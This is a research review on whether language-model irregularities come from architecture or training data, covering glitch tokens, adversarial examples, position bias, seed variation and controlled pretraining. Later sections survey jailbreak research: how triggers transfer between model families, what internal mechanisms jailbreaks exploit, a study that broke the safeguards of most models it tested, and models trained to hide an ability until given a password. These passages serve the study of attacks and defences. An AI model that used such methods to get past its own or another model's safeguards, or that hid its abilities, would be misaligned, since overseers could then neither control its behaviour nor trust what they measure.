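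A reachable token can still fail, because the test shows only that some vector h would make the token the top prediction. The earlier layers may never produce that vector. GPT-2 has glitch tokens even though all its tokens are reachable, so the geometry of its output layer can't be why they fail.

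## How can an experiment separate architecture from data?

To separate architecture from data, an experimenter has to change one, keep the other fixed and check whether the irregularity changes. Researchers have sometimes blamed both for the same irregularity. For example, the vectors in many language models crowd into a narrow cone. Earlier studies traced this to rare and unused tokens, while *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) attributes it to the attention mechanism itself.

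### Six tests

| Test | If a data gap is the cause | If the architecture is the cause | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the data, keep the design | The failure occurs only with training sets that have the gap | The failure occurs with every training set | New training runs and control of the data |
| Change the design, keep the data | The failure occurs in every design | The failure disappears in some designs | New training runs |
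| Fill the gap and retest | Failures become rarer where the gap was filled, but not in comparable cases left unfilled | Failures stay as common as before | Open weights, a further training run, and open data to find the gap |
| Relate failure to training frequency | Failures concentrate among rare items | Failures are about as common among frequent items | Open data and access to the model |
| Follow checkpoints through training | Failures fade once the relevant examples arrive | Failures persist after many relevant examples | Open weights from several stages of training, ideally with the data in order |
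| Inspect an untrained model | The pattern is absent | The pattern may already be there, whatever the random starting weights | The model's code, but no trained weights |

New training runs give the strongest evidence, because the researcher decides exactly how the models differ. A link between failure and frequency is easier to find but is only a correlation. Pythia and OLMo share a tokenizer but were trained on different data, so comparing them tests the effect of data, although their weight decay also differed. Gated attention is a change to the architecture. The repair by Tang and colleagues changed neither data nor architecture, so it shows which tokens are at fault but not why.

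Some results match neither column. The boundaries between stable regions were absent in untrained models and sharpened with more training, which suggests that the models were learning a real distinction.

Different aspects of one phenomenon can also have different causes. Attention sinks depend on softmax, but Gu and colleagues moved them by changing the training text. When they replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, 14.08% of heads had a sink on the second token and only 1.98% on the first. When they replaced only the second token, the sink stayed on the first, appearing in 20.99% of heads.

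Experimenters must find a gap in the training data before they can fill it. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes the training of a model with 120 billion parameters, reports a count of every token in the model's vocabulary of 131,072. Many tokens never occurred in the training text, including some for numerals in Indian scripts and others for tab indentations and Windows line endings, which an earlier clean-up of the computer code had erased. After the developers changed the training text, all the tab and line-ending tokens occurred in it.

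Full coverage means the gap has closed. To show that the gap caused failures, the developers would have to compare models trained with and without the change, leaving some of the missing tokens out of both as a control.

### An invented experiment with two architectures and two corpora

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model behaves erratically on questions about temperatures in kelvin because its training text rarely mentions them. The researcher prepares one corpus with many passages that mention such temperatures, and a second that replaces those passages with others of similar length and style. The researcher then trains two architectures, A and B, on each corpus with five random seeds per combination, for a total of 20 training runs. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

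Every model answers the same pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair have the same meaning but different wording. A model fails on a pair if its output probabilities differ greatly between the two questions. The table shows three hypothetical outcomes, with failure rates averaged over the seeds.

| Main cause | A, with gap | A, without gap | B, with gap | B, without gap | Data effect | Architecture effect | Interaction |
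|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 40% | 3% | 38% | 2% | 36.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Architecture | 40% | 38% | 3% | 2% | 1.5 | 36.5 | 1 |
| Both together | 40% | 3% | 4% | 2% | 19.5 | 18.5 | 35 |

The last three columns are in percentage points. For the outcome in which data is the main cause, the calculations are

data effect = ½ [(40 − 3) + (38 − 2)] = 36.5

architecture effect = ½ [(40 − 38) + (3 − 2)] = 1.5

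interaction = (40 − 3) − (38 − 2) = 1

The data effect is the average rise in the failure rate due to the gap, and the architecture effect is the average difference in the failure rate between A and B. The interaction is how much more the gap raises the failure rate in A than in B. Here the gap raises it by 37 points in A and 36 in B, so the gap's effect hardly depends on the architecture.

Several seeds are necessary because two runs with the same architecture and corpus can differ. If failure rates typically vary by 3 points between seeds, the estimated effects of data and architecture each have a standard error of about 1.3 points. The architecture effect of 1.5 points could then easily be due to chance, but the data effect of 36.5 points could not. Testing each model on more questions doesn't solve this problem, because it only measures the same 20 models more precisely.

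If architecture is the main cause, A fails about 40% of the time with either corpus, and B hardly ever fails.

When both causes are needed, the averages are misleading because they attribute about half of the failures to data and half to architecture. Filling the gap in A's training data reduces the failure rate from 40% to 3%, and switching from A to B without filling the gap reduces it to 4%. Either remedy removes nearly all the failures because neither the gap nor A's design is enough to cause them alone.

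A small architecture effect doesn't rule out every architectural cause, because the experiment tests only the differences between A and B. If both use softmax attention and softmax causes the failures, all four combinations will fail at a similar rate. The same will happen if the questions are flawed and the right answer changes within each pair.

### Features and bugs in image classifiers

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) is the classic attempt to separate a property of the data from a quirk of the model. A change too small for people to notice can make an image classifier mistake a dog for a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues asked whether such changes exploit mistakes in one network or real patterns in photographs. Non-robust features, as they called such patterns, help predict the right label, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

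The researchers trained an ordinary classifier and chose a wrong class for every training image. They altered each image slightly so that the classifier assigned it to the chosen class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the altered images looked like normal photographs with incorrect labels. The researchers trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

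The new classifier did much better than guessing on real photographs, both from CIFAR-10 and from a restricted version of ImageNet, another photograph collection. If the changes had exploited only quirks of the original classifier, the new one should have learned nothing useful about real photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
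| Altered images, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule might label all the dogs as horses. A classifier that learned from the visible shapes would then classify a real dog as a horse, and its accuracy would be close to zero. The 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 must therefore come mostly from patterns that people don't see.

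The result for random labels is less clear. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the alterations might also add faint traces of ordinary, robust features of the new class. He estimated that these traces could explain at least 23.5% out of the 88% accuracy. This objection is weaker for the fixed rule, because the much stronger visible shapes there point to the wrong answer.

Ilyas and colleagues also used a network trained to resist attacks to build a training set that contained mainly the features this network relied on. A new classifier trained on this set in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly robust. As a control, they built another set in the same way from an ordinary network, and the classifier trained on it was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results held when the new classifier had a different architecture from the network used to build the set.

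This is strong evidence that a property of the data can make classifiers fragile. That property is the presence of non-robust features, not a gap in the data. Ordinary photographs contain these features, so more photographs of the same kind would contain them too.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that fragility can also be specific to an individual model. He looked for small changes that fooled one network but not ten others that shared its architecture and training data and had different random starting weights. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. The table compares these changes with ordinary ones under two size limits, one for each pixel and one for the whole image.

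| Type of change | Fools the original network | Also fools a newly trained network | Accuracy on correct labels after relabelling | Accuracy on shifted labels after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, limit per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Specific to one network, limit per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, limit for whole image | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
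| Specific to one network, limit for whole image | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The network-specific changes fooled the original network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new one. They also failed the relabelling test, because the new classifier learned the visible shapes with their shifted labels and so was almost always wrong about real photographs.

All these networks shared an architecture and a training set, so neither can explain why a change fooled one network and not the others. The difference must come from chance in training, such as the random starting weights. The architecture or the data may still explain why networks have such weak points at all.

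Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all such changes exploit real features, only that some do, so fixing quirks in models would not be enough. They added that the changes from which a new classifier learned nothing were the ones that didn't transfer, which supports their explanation of transfer. Both kinds of weakness therefore exist in image classifiers, and the search method determines which kind a researcher finds.

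The debate has continued, and Gorton and Lewis titled their superposition study in direct response to it. All these experiments used images, so the results may not carry over to text.

### When neither cause is enough alone

Nakkiran also built a simple case in which fragility occurs only when two causes are present. The task is to tell almost black images from almost white ones. Each pixel has a little random noise, and 10% of the training images have the wrong label. The classes are so far apart that a linear classifier could tolerate a change of up to 0.9 in every pixel, on a scale where black and white differ by 2.

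He trained a standard image network on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of their training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of only 0.01 per pixel was then enough to reverse its answer for almost every test image. To fit an isolated wrong label, the network had to change its output steeply around the mislabeled image.

The problem arose because the data contained wrong labels and a flexible network trained for long enough to fit them. The same network was robust after a single pass through the same images, so wrong labels alone did not cause the problem. Long training alone would not have caused it either, because fitting correct labels would not have required such a steep network.

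A similar interaction may affect language models. They often use information at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) looked for the origin of this pattern in untrained models. Before training, attention scores are close to zero, so attention at each token averages that token and all earlier ones almost equally.

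In a small example, a model has two layers and five tokens, and each layer keeps half of the old vector and takes the other half from attention. In matrix form, a layer is

N = ½I + ½M, with Mᵢⱼ = 1/i for j ≤ i and 0 otherwise,

where I is the identity matrix. The bottom row of N² gives each token's share of influence on the final vector. From first to last, the shares are 21%, 16%, 14%, 12% and 36%. The first token has the most routes to the end, as in the count by Barbero and colleagues, while the last token has the direct route through the residual stream. The tokens between them have less of either advantage.

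Chowdhury measured the same U-shaped pattern in Qwen2-0.5B with random weights, using 2,048 tokens. The measurements had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theory, and removing the rotary position encoding made almost no difference. The trained version kept the broad U shape but added sharp peaks. When the prompts were made of 300-token excerpts from different documents, the peaks appeared at the boundaries between excerpts, so training had taught the model to respond to these boundaries.

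The architecture therefore favours both ends of a prompt before the model is trained on any text. Chowdhury measured how strongly each position influences the final vector, but notes that this doesn't directly measure how well a model finds information.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the training data instead, in controlled experiments. Models neglected the middle when the training data was biased towards the first and last positions, but not with the other position biases tested. The architecture may therefore create a tendency that causes wrong answers only with certain training data. This remains a hypothesis, because the two studies used different models and measured different things.

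An untrained model can also have features that come from chance. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), untrained transformers give certain tokens probabilities orders of magnitude higher than others, and the random starting weights determine which tokens they prefer. Traces of this preference remain detectable after extensive training. A researcher who inspected only one untrained model might blame the architecture for a preference that would change with another random seed. A pattern is good evidence about the architecture only if it recurs across many seeds.

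### Controlled training experiments on language models

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) describes a controlled pretraining experiment as one that trains models from scratch to isolate the effect of a specific change to the data, architecture or training objective. Few open training runs include such experiments. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have run them on language models, but mostly to study knowledge, bias or average performance rather than abrupt changes in output between similar prompts.

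Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of data in *Rewriting History*. They took OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters back to an early stage of training, edited the text that came next, and trained them again from that point. This requires the saved weights, the internal state of the training algorithm and the training data in its original order, which few developers publish.

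In one experiment, researchers chose facts that a model had just learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They replaced every document in the preceding batch of training text that mentioned both names in a fact, such as "France" and "Paris". Accuracy on these facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name completely stopped the model from learning these facts. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

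The documents therefore helped cause the learning, but those with both names weren't the only cause. The stronger result is harder to interpret because it came from replacing every document that contained either name, which changed 17% to 44% of the text. Replacing only the documents that contained both names changed at most 5%. Nadkarni and colleagues warn that large replacements also change word frequencies and the mix of subjects.

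They also filled gaps by moving relevant documents earlier in training. The models then learned more of the facts early, though not all of them. The same method could test whether a sparsely covered kind of prompt becomes less fragile once the model trains on examples of it.

Training a separate model for each question takes a lot of compute, so Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single training run of 210 billion tokens. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the data. The original OLMo-2-1B, trained without these changes, served as a control. On questions unrelated to the experiments, the two models scored 55.15% and 55.51%, so the changes had little effect on general performance.

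One experiment added texts about invented people and things, and adjusted the texts' frequency every 1,000 steps according to how well the model recalled the facts. By the end, the model answered 25% of the related questions correctly. Deliberately changing the frequency gives better evidence of cause than observing that models often fail to recall rare facts.

Experiments in a shared run could influence one another. To check, the researchers briefly trained a model on the data for each experiment and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant effects among the ten experiments. But when they did the same with standard tests, training on the answers to one science test raised the score on a related test by 6.2 points. A shared run also can't compare architectures, since all its experiments use the same model.

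To isolate the effect of architecture, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained a transformer and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order, with six seeds for each architecture (*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*). From training step 80 onwards, the probabilities the models assigned to words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between different architectures.

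This suggests that most ordinary predictions depend much more on the data than on the choice between these architectures. But the comparison used about 78,000 words in natural sentences. The correlation could stay high even if the architectures' predictions differed completely on a hundred of those words, and irregularities may be that rare.

*LLMs on the Line* (2025) has the same limitation. It examines how a model's average prediction error on one collection of text relates to its error on another. Changing the training data shifted this relationship substantially, while changing the tokenizer or the architecture had little effect. The researchers didn't have models for every combination of training data, tokenizer and architecture, so they couldn't fully test for interactions.

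*Physics of Language Models* (2026) studies architecture by comparing 64 models of three sizes. Models of the same size share their training tokens, data order, seed and tokenizer. The researchers tested them before any training on instructions or reasoning, because differences in that training could be mistaken for differences in architecture.

*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) comes closer to the invented design with two corpora and two architectures. It trains three kinds of model on each of two corpora of matched size, with two seeds. However, each corpus has its own tokenizer, and documents average about 1,089 words in one corpus and 9 in the other. A difference between models trained on different corpora could therefore come from subject matter, document length or the tokenizer.

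Data attribution estimates which training documents influenced a particular output. Bordt and Pawelczyk explain that older methods retrain tens to thousands of models on different parts of the data, while newer ones avoid retraining and can handle large language models. Data attribution could help find the examples that shaped a model's behaviour near a fragile prompt. But an estimate made without retraining does not directly test cause. To confirm it, a researcher would have to remove the documents, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes.

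### Common mistakes

Many claims about irregularities come from tests without control prompts. Suppose a model fails on 30% of prompts that contain a rare word. If it fails on 27% of the same prompts when a common synonym replaces that word, the rare word accounts for only about three percentage points of the failure rate.

Testing a remedy only on prompts that the original model failed can make it look effective even if it does nothing. Suppose a model fails on 200 of 10,000 prompts by chance, and a researcher trains a new model on more data. If the new model also fails on a random 2% of prompts, it will fail on only about four of the original 200. The extra data will seem to have fixed 98% of the failures, although the overall failure rate hasn't changed.

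Nadkarni and colleagues saw the same effect in their results and controlled for it. In one test, they selected science questions that the 7-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. When they repeated the training with exactly the same data, accuracy on these questions was only 78%. They attribute such differences to small variations in how the processors divide up the work. Replacing relevant documents reduced accuracy to 65%. Without the repeated run, the replacement would seem to have lowered accuracy by 35 points, but its real effect was about 13 points.

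Rarity is easy to confuse with other properties, because rare words are often longer, occur in more unusual sentences and consist of more tokens. Michaelov and colleagues found that a word's frequency had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.69 with one measure of how well its meaning fitted the context, but only about 0.35 with a measure based on different text. An apparent link between failure and poor fit could therefore be partly due to frequency, and an apparent link between failure and frequency could be partly due to fit. To make their models comparable, the researchers used only words that were a single token in every model and came fifth or later in the sentence. A study of rare words needs to match rare and common words in a similar way.

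Researchers sometimes use "architecture" for everything inside a model, including the weights, which come from training. The tokenizer is another separate factor. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two models with the same design but different tokenizers built from the same corpus. The tokenizers shared 90% of their vocabulary. One used the remaining 10% for phrases of several words, and the other used it for more word fragments. The tokenizer with phrases produced far fewer tokens whose embeddings resembled those of unused tokens.

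The training objective can also differ. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) compares GPT-2 and RoBERTa models with the same number of layers, attention heads and dimensions. The two networks are almost the same, but GPT-2 learns to predict the next token, while RoBERTa learns to fill in hidden ones. If only one of them had an irregularity, the objective could be the cause.

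## Do the same irregularities recur across prompts and models?

The same types of irregularity appear in many models. For example, stable regions occur in the GPT, Pythia, OLMo and Qwen families. A particular failure found with one input in one model carries over to other models much less reliably. When it does, the reason may be similar training data rather than a shared architecture.

### Four levels of repetition

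A researcher who has seen a model fail once can repeat the test in four ways.

| What the researcher repeats | What a repeated failure shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt, sampled again | The failure was not a rare random draw | Whether it depends on the exact wording |
| The same request in other words or a new context | The failure does not depend on one exact string | Whether it is peculiar to one trained model |
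| The same test on a model trained from another seed | The failure was not an accident of one training run | Whether the design or the data causes it |
| The same test on another model family | The failure is not peculiar to one developer's models | Whether the families share data, a tokenizer or a design feature |

One or two responses are too few to check whether a failure recurs, even on the same prompt. If a model fails in 20% of its responses to a prompt, one response has a 20% chance of showing the failure, while ten responses have an 89% chance of showing it at least once. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer requests it should refuse. They took ten responses to each prompt and recorded both the average and the highest score.

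The two scores can give very different impressions. A failure that occurs in 5% of responses has a low average, but it has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten responses. A study that reports only the worst of ten responses makes rare failures look common. Repetition is still necessary at a temperature of zero because GPT-4's responses varied even at that setting, as Angell and colleagues point out.

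### What five failures in seven models show

Suppose a failure appears in five of seven models. The observed rate is 71%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 96%. Its lower limit is the failure rate p at which five or more failures in seven models would have a probability of only 2.5%:

21p⁵(1 − p)² + 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.29

The upper limit, about 96%, is the failure rate at which five or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%. The failure might therefore affect anywhere from less than a third of comparable models to nearly all of them. With 50 failures in 70 models, the interval would narrow to between 59% and 82%.

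A control prompt can weaken the result further. Suppose two of the five models that failed also fail on the control, an ordinary prompt of similar length and subject, and all the other models pass it. Only three models then fail on one prompt but not the other. If both prompts were equally likely to cause a failure, all three would still fail on the same prompt one time in four.

The interval also assumes that the seven models are independent. Several versions of Llama provide less information than the same number of unrelated models, so the real uncertainty is greater than the interval shows. A report should give the number of models and how they are related, the number of prompts, the number of responses to each prompt, the failure rate on matched control prompts, and an interval for each rate.

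### Models trained from other seeds

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All 50 runs used the same documents. The seed determined the starting weights and how the training program shuffled and joined the documents.

Runs of the same size usually had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they agreed only moderately on individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

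κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer, and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. With four equally common answers, chance agreement would be 25%, and two runs with a kappa of 0.5 would give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

An error in one run is therefore often missing from another run with the same design and documents, so chance in training must contribute to such errors. However, these models are small, and many of the differences may be between guesses, so the result may not apply to larger models.

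Two of the 50 training runs were outliers, with sudden jumps in training error and unusual final accuracy. Both were among the ten runs that trained models with 410 million parameters.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the output probabilities of five of the ten runs at each size, using 4,662 positions in ordinary text. Early in training, the models learned how common each token is, and their predictions became very similar. They then began to use context in different ways, and their predictions became less similar even though all of them were getting better. Later, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ones hardly did.

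The runs ended up fairly similar at positions where the next token was common. Where it was rare, they were less alike at the end of training than at the start. Untrained models are very similar because they give every token nearly the same probability, so this divergence doesn't mean that training made the predictions worse. But it fits the idea that sparse data leaves more of a model's behaviour to chance. Rare tokens are also more often nouns, verbs and adjectives, on which the runs diverged more than on words such as "the" and "of". An analysis that considered frequency and part of speech together supported the main results.

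Fehlauer and colleagues grouped the positions by the token that came next, so their study doesn't show what models do after reading a rare token. Still, it suggests how a gap in the data could cause errors in every training run, though not the same ones. For example, every run might mishandle an unused token but produce different output, because the token's untrained vector differs between runs. A study that counted only identical outputs would miss the shared fault.

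### Transfer between model families

In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested triggers, strings of text that can make a model answer requests it should refuse. They found that triggers transferred poorly and inconsistently across 13 open models. Researchers had previously believed that certain triggers could work on many different models.

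Most triggers found on models that had learned to refuse through fine-tuning also worked on the same model with new requests from five other subject areas. A failure can therefore recur across many prompts and still be specific to a few models.

Models trained by preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, were extremely hard to mislead, even with triggers found on the same model. This suggests that the weakness depends heavily on training, but the comparison was not controlled because models from different developers can differ in many other ways.

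Angell and colleagues looked for a pattern behind the inconsistent transfer. They tested 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 70 billion parameters on 10,329 jailbreak prompts. They then measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts. For each harmless prompt, they found the 100 others with the nearest vectors in each model and calculated how far the two lists overlapped:

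similarity = neighbours on both lists / neighbours on either list

If the two lists typically share 50 prompts, the similarity is 50/150, or 33%. Two random lists would share about one prompt, for a similarity of about 0.5%. Because the measure uses only the lists of neighbours, it can compare models with vectors of different lengths.

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then tested how well a jailbreak's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed on the other. The predictions were never poor for pairs with very similar representations, but they were also good for some dissimilar pairs. Similarity and prediction quality were more closely linked among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

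Jailbreak transfer can be predictable even when most jailbreaks don't transfer. Suppose only ten of 10,000 prompts succeed on the second model, and these are the ten with the highest scores on the first. Scores on the first model would then perfectly predict which prompts succeed on the second.

### Changes to inputs and changes to activations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that changes to a model's input can transfer to other models, but changes to its internal activations transfer only if the models arrange their vectors similarly.

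They start with two networks that give the same output for every input. Network A turns an input x into a vector φ(x) and outputs w · φ(x). Network B uses the vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. In network B's output, Q cancels out:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

Any change to x therefore affects both networks equally. But adding a vector δ to each network's internal vector changes A's output by w · δ and B's by w · Qδ. For example, if w and δ are both (1, 0) and Q rotates vectors by 90°, A's output rises by 1 and B's doesn't change.

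When Q is a random rotation in many dimensions, very little of the effect carries over. Suppose δ is the vector of a given length that changes A's output most. The ratio of the change in B's output to the change in A's then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√H, where H is the number of dimensions. With 896 dimensions, as in Qwen2-0.5B, B's output typically changes by about 3% as much as A's, and half the time in the opposite direction.

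Separately trained networks don't compute exactly the same function, and training on similar data may align their vectors better than a random rotation would. The algebra therefore shows only that internal changes aren't guaranteed to transfer between networks.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether changes found using some networks also work on others, using ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the images worked about as well or slightly less well on networks that weren't used to find them, while changes to internal vectors worked much less often. Of these, changes to the first layer's vectors transferred best, perhaps because the networks have diverged less by that point. Image changes don't always transfer either, since Nakkiran had already found some that fooled only one network.

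In language models, changes made directly to the input vectors mostly had no effect on other models with vectors of the same length, and transferred only between models with closely aligned representations. For changes to text, the researchers relied on an earlier study of different models, so this comparison is less direct than the one with image classifiers.

Many model families can have stable regions, even though a vector on a region's boundary in one model has no special position in another. Finding stable regions in several models therefore doesn't mean that a single input will reach a boundary in all of them.

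### Why recurrence does not identify the cause

A failure that appears in many transformers could come from their architecture or from something else they share. Models from different developers are trained on overlapping collections of web pages, some use the same tokenizer, and some are trained on text generated by other models.

Training data alone can determine whether a failure recurs across models. Stevinson and colleagues studied small networks that all had the same basic design. As the training data led the networks to arrange their features more similarly, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%.

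Gupta and colleagues found signs of a shared origin in models that process both images and text. They took text changes found on two of these models and tested them on 14 others, with success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. The changes seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model, while the image-processing component made little or no difference.

Angell and colleagues trained models on harmless answers written by models from other families. This made the models' representations more similar and jailbreaks more likely to transfer between them, even though their architectures had not changed. The extra training probably also changed the models in other ways, so similarity may not explain the whole increase in transfer.

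Conversely, a failure that does not recur could still have an architectural cause, if chance in training determines where each model's weak points are.

### One internal mechanism or several?

Jailbreaks that look very different might still work in the same way inside a model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found that a direction taken from the activations for one class of jailbreaks could make other classes less effective, even classes with little similarity in meaning. They also found that effective jailbreaks noticeably weakened the model's internal signal that a request was harmful, and they suggest that this may be a common mechanism.

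Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts of 35 kinds and trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the activations of five open models whether a jailbreak would succeed. On kinds of jailbreak in the training data, the probes were right at least 70% of the time for all five models, and more than 80% of the time for three of them.

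The researchers then left each of the ten most successful kinds of jailbreak out of training in turn. On the omitted kind, the probes' average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. Only the probes for a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning did consistently better. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different features of the prompt.

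The two studies measured different things, so both results can be correct. Ball and colleagues changed a model's activations and observed the effect. A vector that made the model more cautious in general would reduce every class of jailbreak, even if each class worked differently. Kirch and colleagues tested how well probes predict. A probe may learn the style of the jailbreaks in its training data and then fail on a new style, even if all the jailbreaks eventually weaken the same internal signal.

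Different jailbreaks might therefore begin with different features of the prompt but have the same effect in later layers. To test this, researchers could apply both methods to the same models and classes. They would also need to compare Ball and colleagues' direction with one that simply makes the model refuse more often, including on harmless requests.

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, looked for a common pattern in the shape of whole clouds of activations. They connected all points within a certain distance of each other and recorded how groups merged and loops appeared as that distance increased. For example, four points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line merge into one group through three connections of length 1. Moving the last point to 10 changes the lengths to 1, 1 and 8, which raises their average.

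In all six models tested, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, activations from manipulated inputs merged at greater distances and formed fewer loops than those from normal inputs. The researchers found a similar pattern in models they had trained to hide an ability until the prompt contained a password, but they tested this condition on only two models.

A classifier that used these measurements separated the two kinds of input perfectly in Mistral 7B, but each example it classified summarised 4,096 activations. A standard linear method that classified one activation at a time was 99.5% accurate in the first layer and 100% accurate in the four later layers tested. The differences in shape are therefore not needed to tell the inputs apart.

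The study by Fay and colleagues is also weak evidence of a common mechanism. The classifiers distinguished kinds of input, not correct and incorrect behaviour, and the manipulated inputs differed from the normal ones in content, which might partly explain the pattern. The six models come from only three developers, so they are not six independent tests.

### Unreadable text that carries meaning

A model's response to gibberish may reflect meaning that people can't see rather than a fault in the model. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for strings that look like noise to people but from which models can recover the meaning of an ordinary passage. They used two models in the search and tested the strings on five others, including GPT-4o.

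The models had to answer plainly worded questions about each string. One test used invented facts, so that the models couldn't answer from memory, and the other used 100 simple mathematics problems. As a control, the researchers shuffled the words of the original passages and added symbols.

| Test | Models | Ordinary text | Shuffled control | Unreadable strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Two used in the search | 93% | 48% | 90% |
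| Invented facts | Five others | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Mathematics | Two used in the search | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Mathematics | Five others | 88% | 27% | 54% |

All five of the other models did better with the unreadable strings than with the shuffled-word control on both tests, so several model families can get information from the strings that they can't get from the shuffled words. Duan and colleagues conclude that the strings are not random faults of particular models. They found that models filter out much of the noise and recover the meaning from the relevant words that remain.

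The examples still contain recognisable words and numbers from the original passages, which helps explain the result. The lower accuracy in mathematics shows that much of the information is lost or hard to use. The models probably learned from similar text, so their shared ability to interpret the strings doesn't have to come from the architecture.

In a second experiment, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples that paired unreadable instructions with ordinary answers. In a standard comparison of chat responses, these models did about as well as models trained with readable instructions. This is weaker evidence because models can learn a lot from the answers alone. On a test of common sense, Llama 3 8B scored 57.9% after training with the unreadable instructions and 60.4% after training with no instructions.

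## Can anyone exploit these irregularities systematically?

Paim and colleagues report breaking the safeguards of most of the seven language models they tested, and they attribute this to latent-space discontinuities caused by sparse training data. Their results are evidence that the safeguards failed, but not that discontinuities or sparse data were the cause. Other experiments show that someone who can change a model's activations directly has far more control over its output than someone who can only type text.

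### Did discontinuities cause the failures?

Six of the models gave unsafe answers on at least nine of the ten tasks, and the seventh did so on only one. The researchers used public interfaces and had no access to the models' weights or training data, so they couldn't measure activations or how densely the training data covered their inputs. Without activations, nobody can tell whether a model's output changed steeply anywhere in latent space, let alone jumped.

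They also changed several features of the input at once, and no control isolated the effect of rare text, so the rare text may have caused most of the failures or none of them.

A simpler explanation fits the results equally well. Safety training may not have covered inputs of this kind, as the argument by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt suggests. Such a gap in the data requires no discontinuity, because the model's output could change gradually everywhere and still be unsafe.

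A further test with an image generator has the same weakness. Search tools matched 11 of 12 generated faces to people online, but the researchers don't report running the same search on faces generated from ordinary prompts. They call their findings "preliminary" and ask for systematic validation. Four measurements would test their explanation.

| Measurement | Result that would support the explanation | Result that would count against it |
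|---|---|---|
| Compare each input with a control that has common text in place of rare text | Many more failures with the rare text | Similar failure rates |
| Record activations in an open-weight model and measure how quickly the output probabilities change around them | Much steeper changes around failing inputs than around controls | Similar steepness |
| Count how often similar text occurs in an open training set | More failures as the text becomes rarer, with length and subject matched | No link between rarity and failure |
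| Train the model further on harmless examples of some of the rare text | Fewer failures with that text, but not with rare text left out of the training | The same change for both, or none |

The first comparison tests only whether rare text matters. If it does, researchers would still need the second comparison to link the failures to an irregularity and the last two to link them to gaps in the training data.

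### Can text produce every activation?

An activation can make a model give a harmful answer even if no text produces that activation. Three mathematical results about prompts and activations address different questions, although they seem to contradict one another on this point.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely lead to different final vectors. A function with this property, which never gives the same output for two inputs, is called injective. For two prompts s and s′, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their final vectors in a model with weights θ:

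h(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|²

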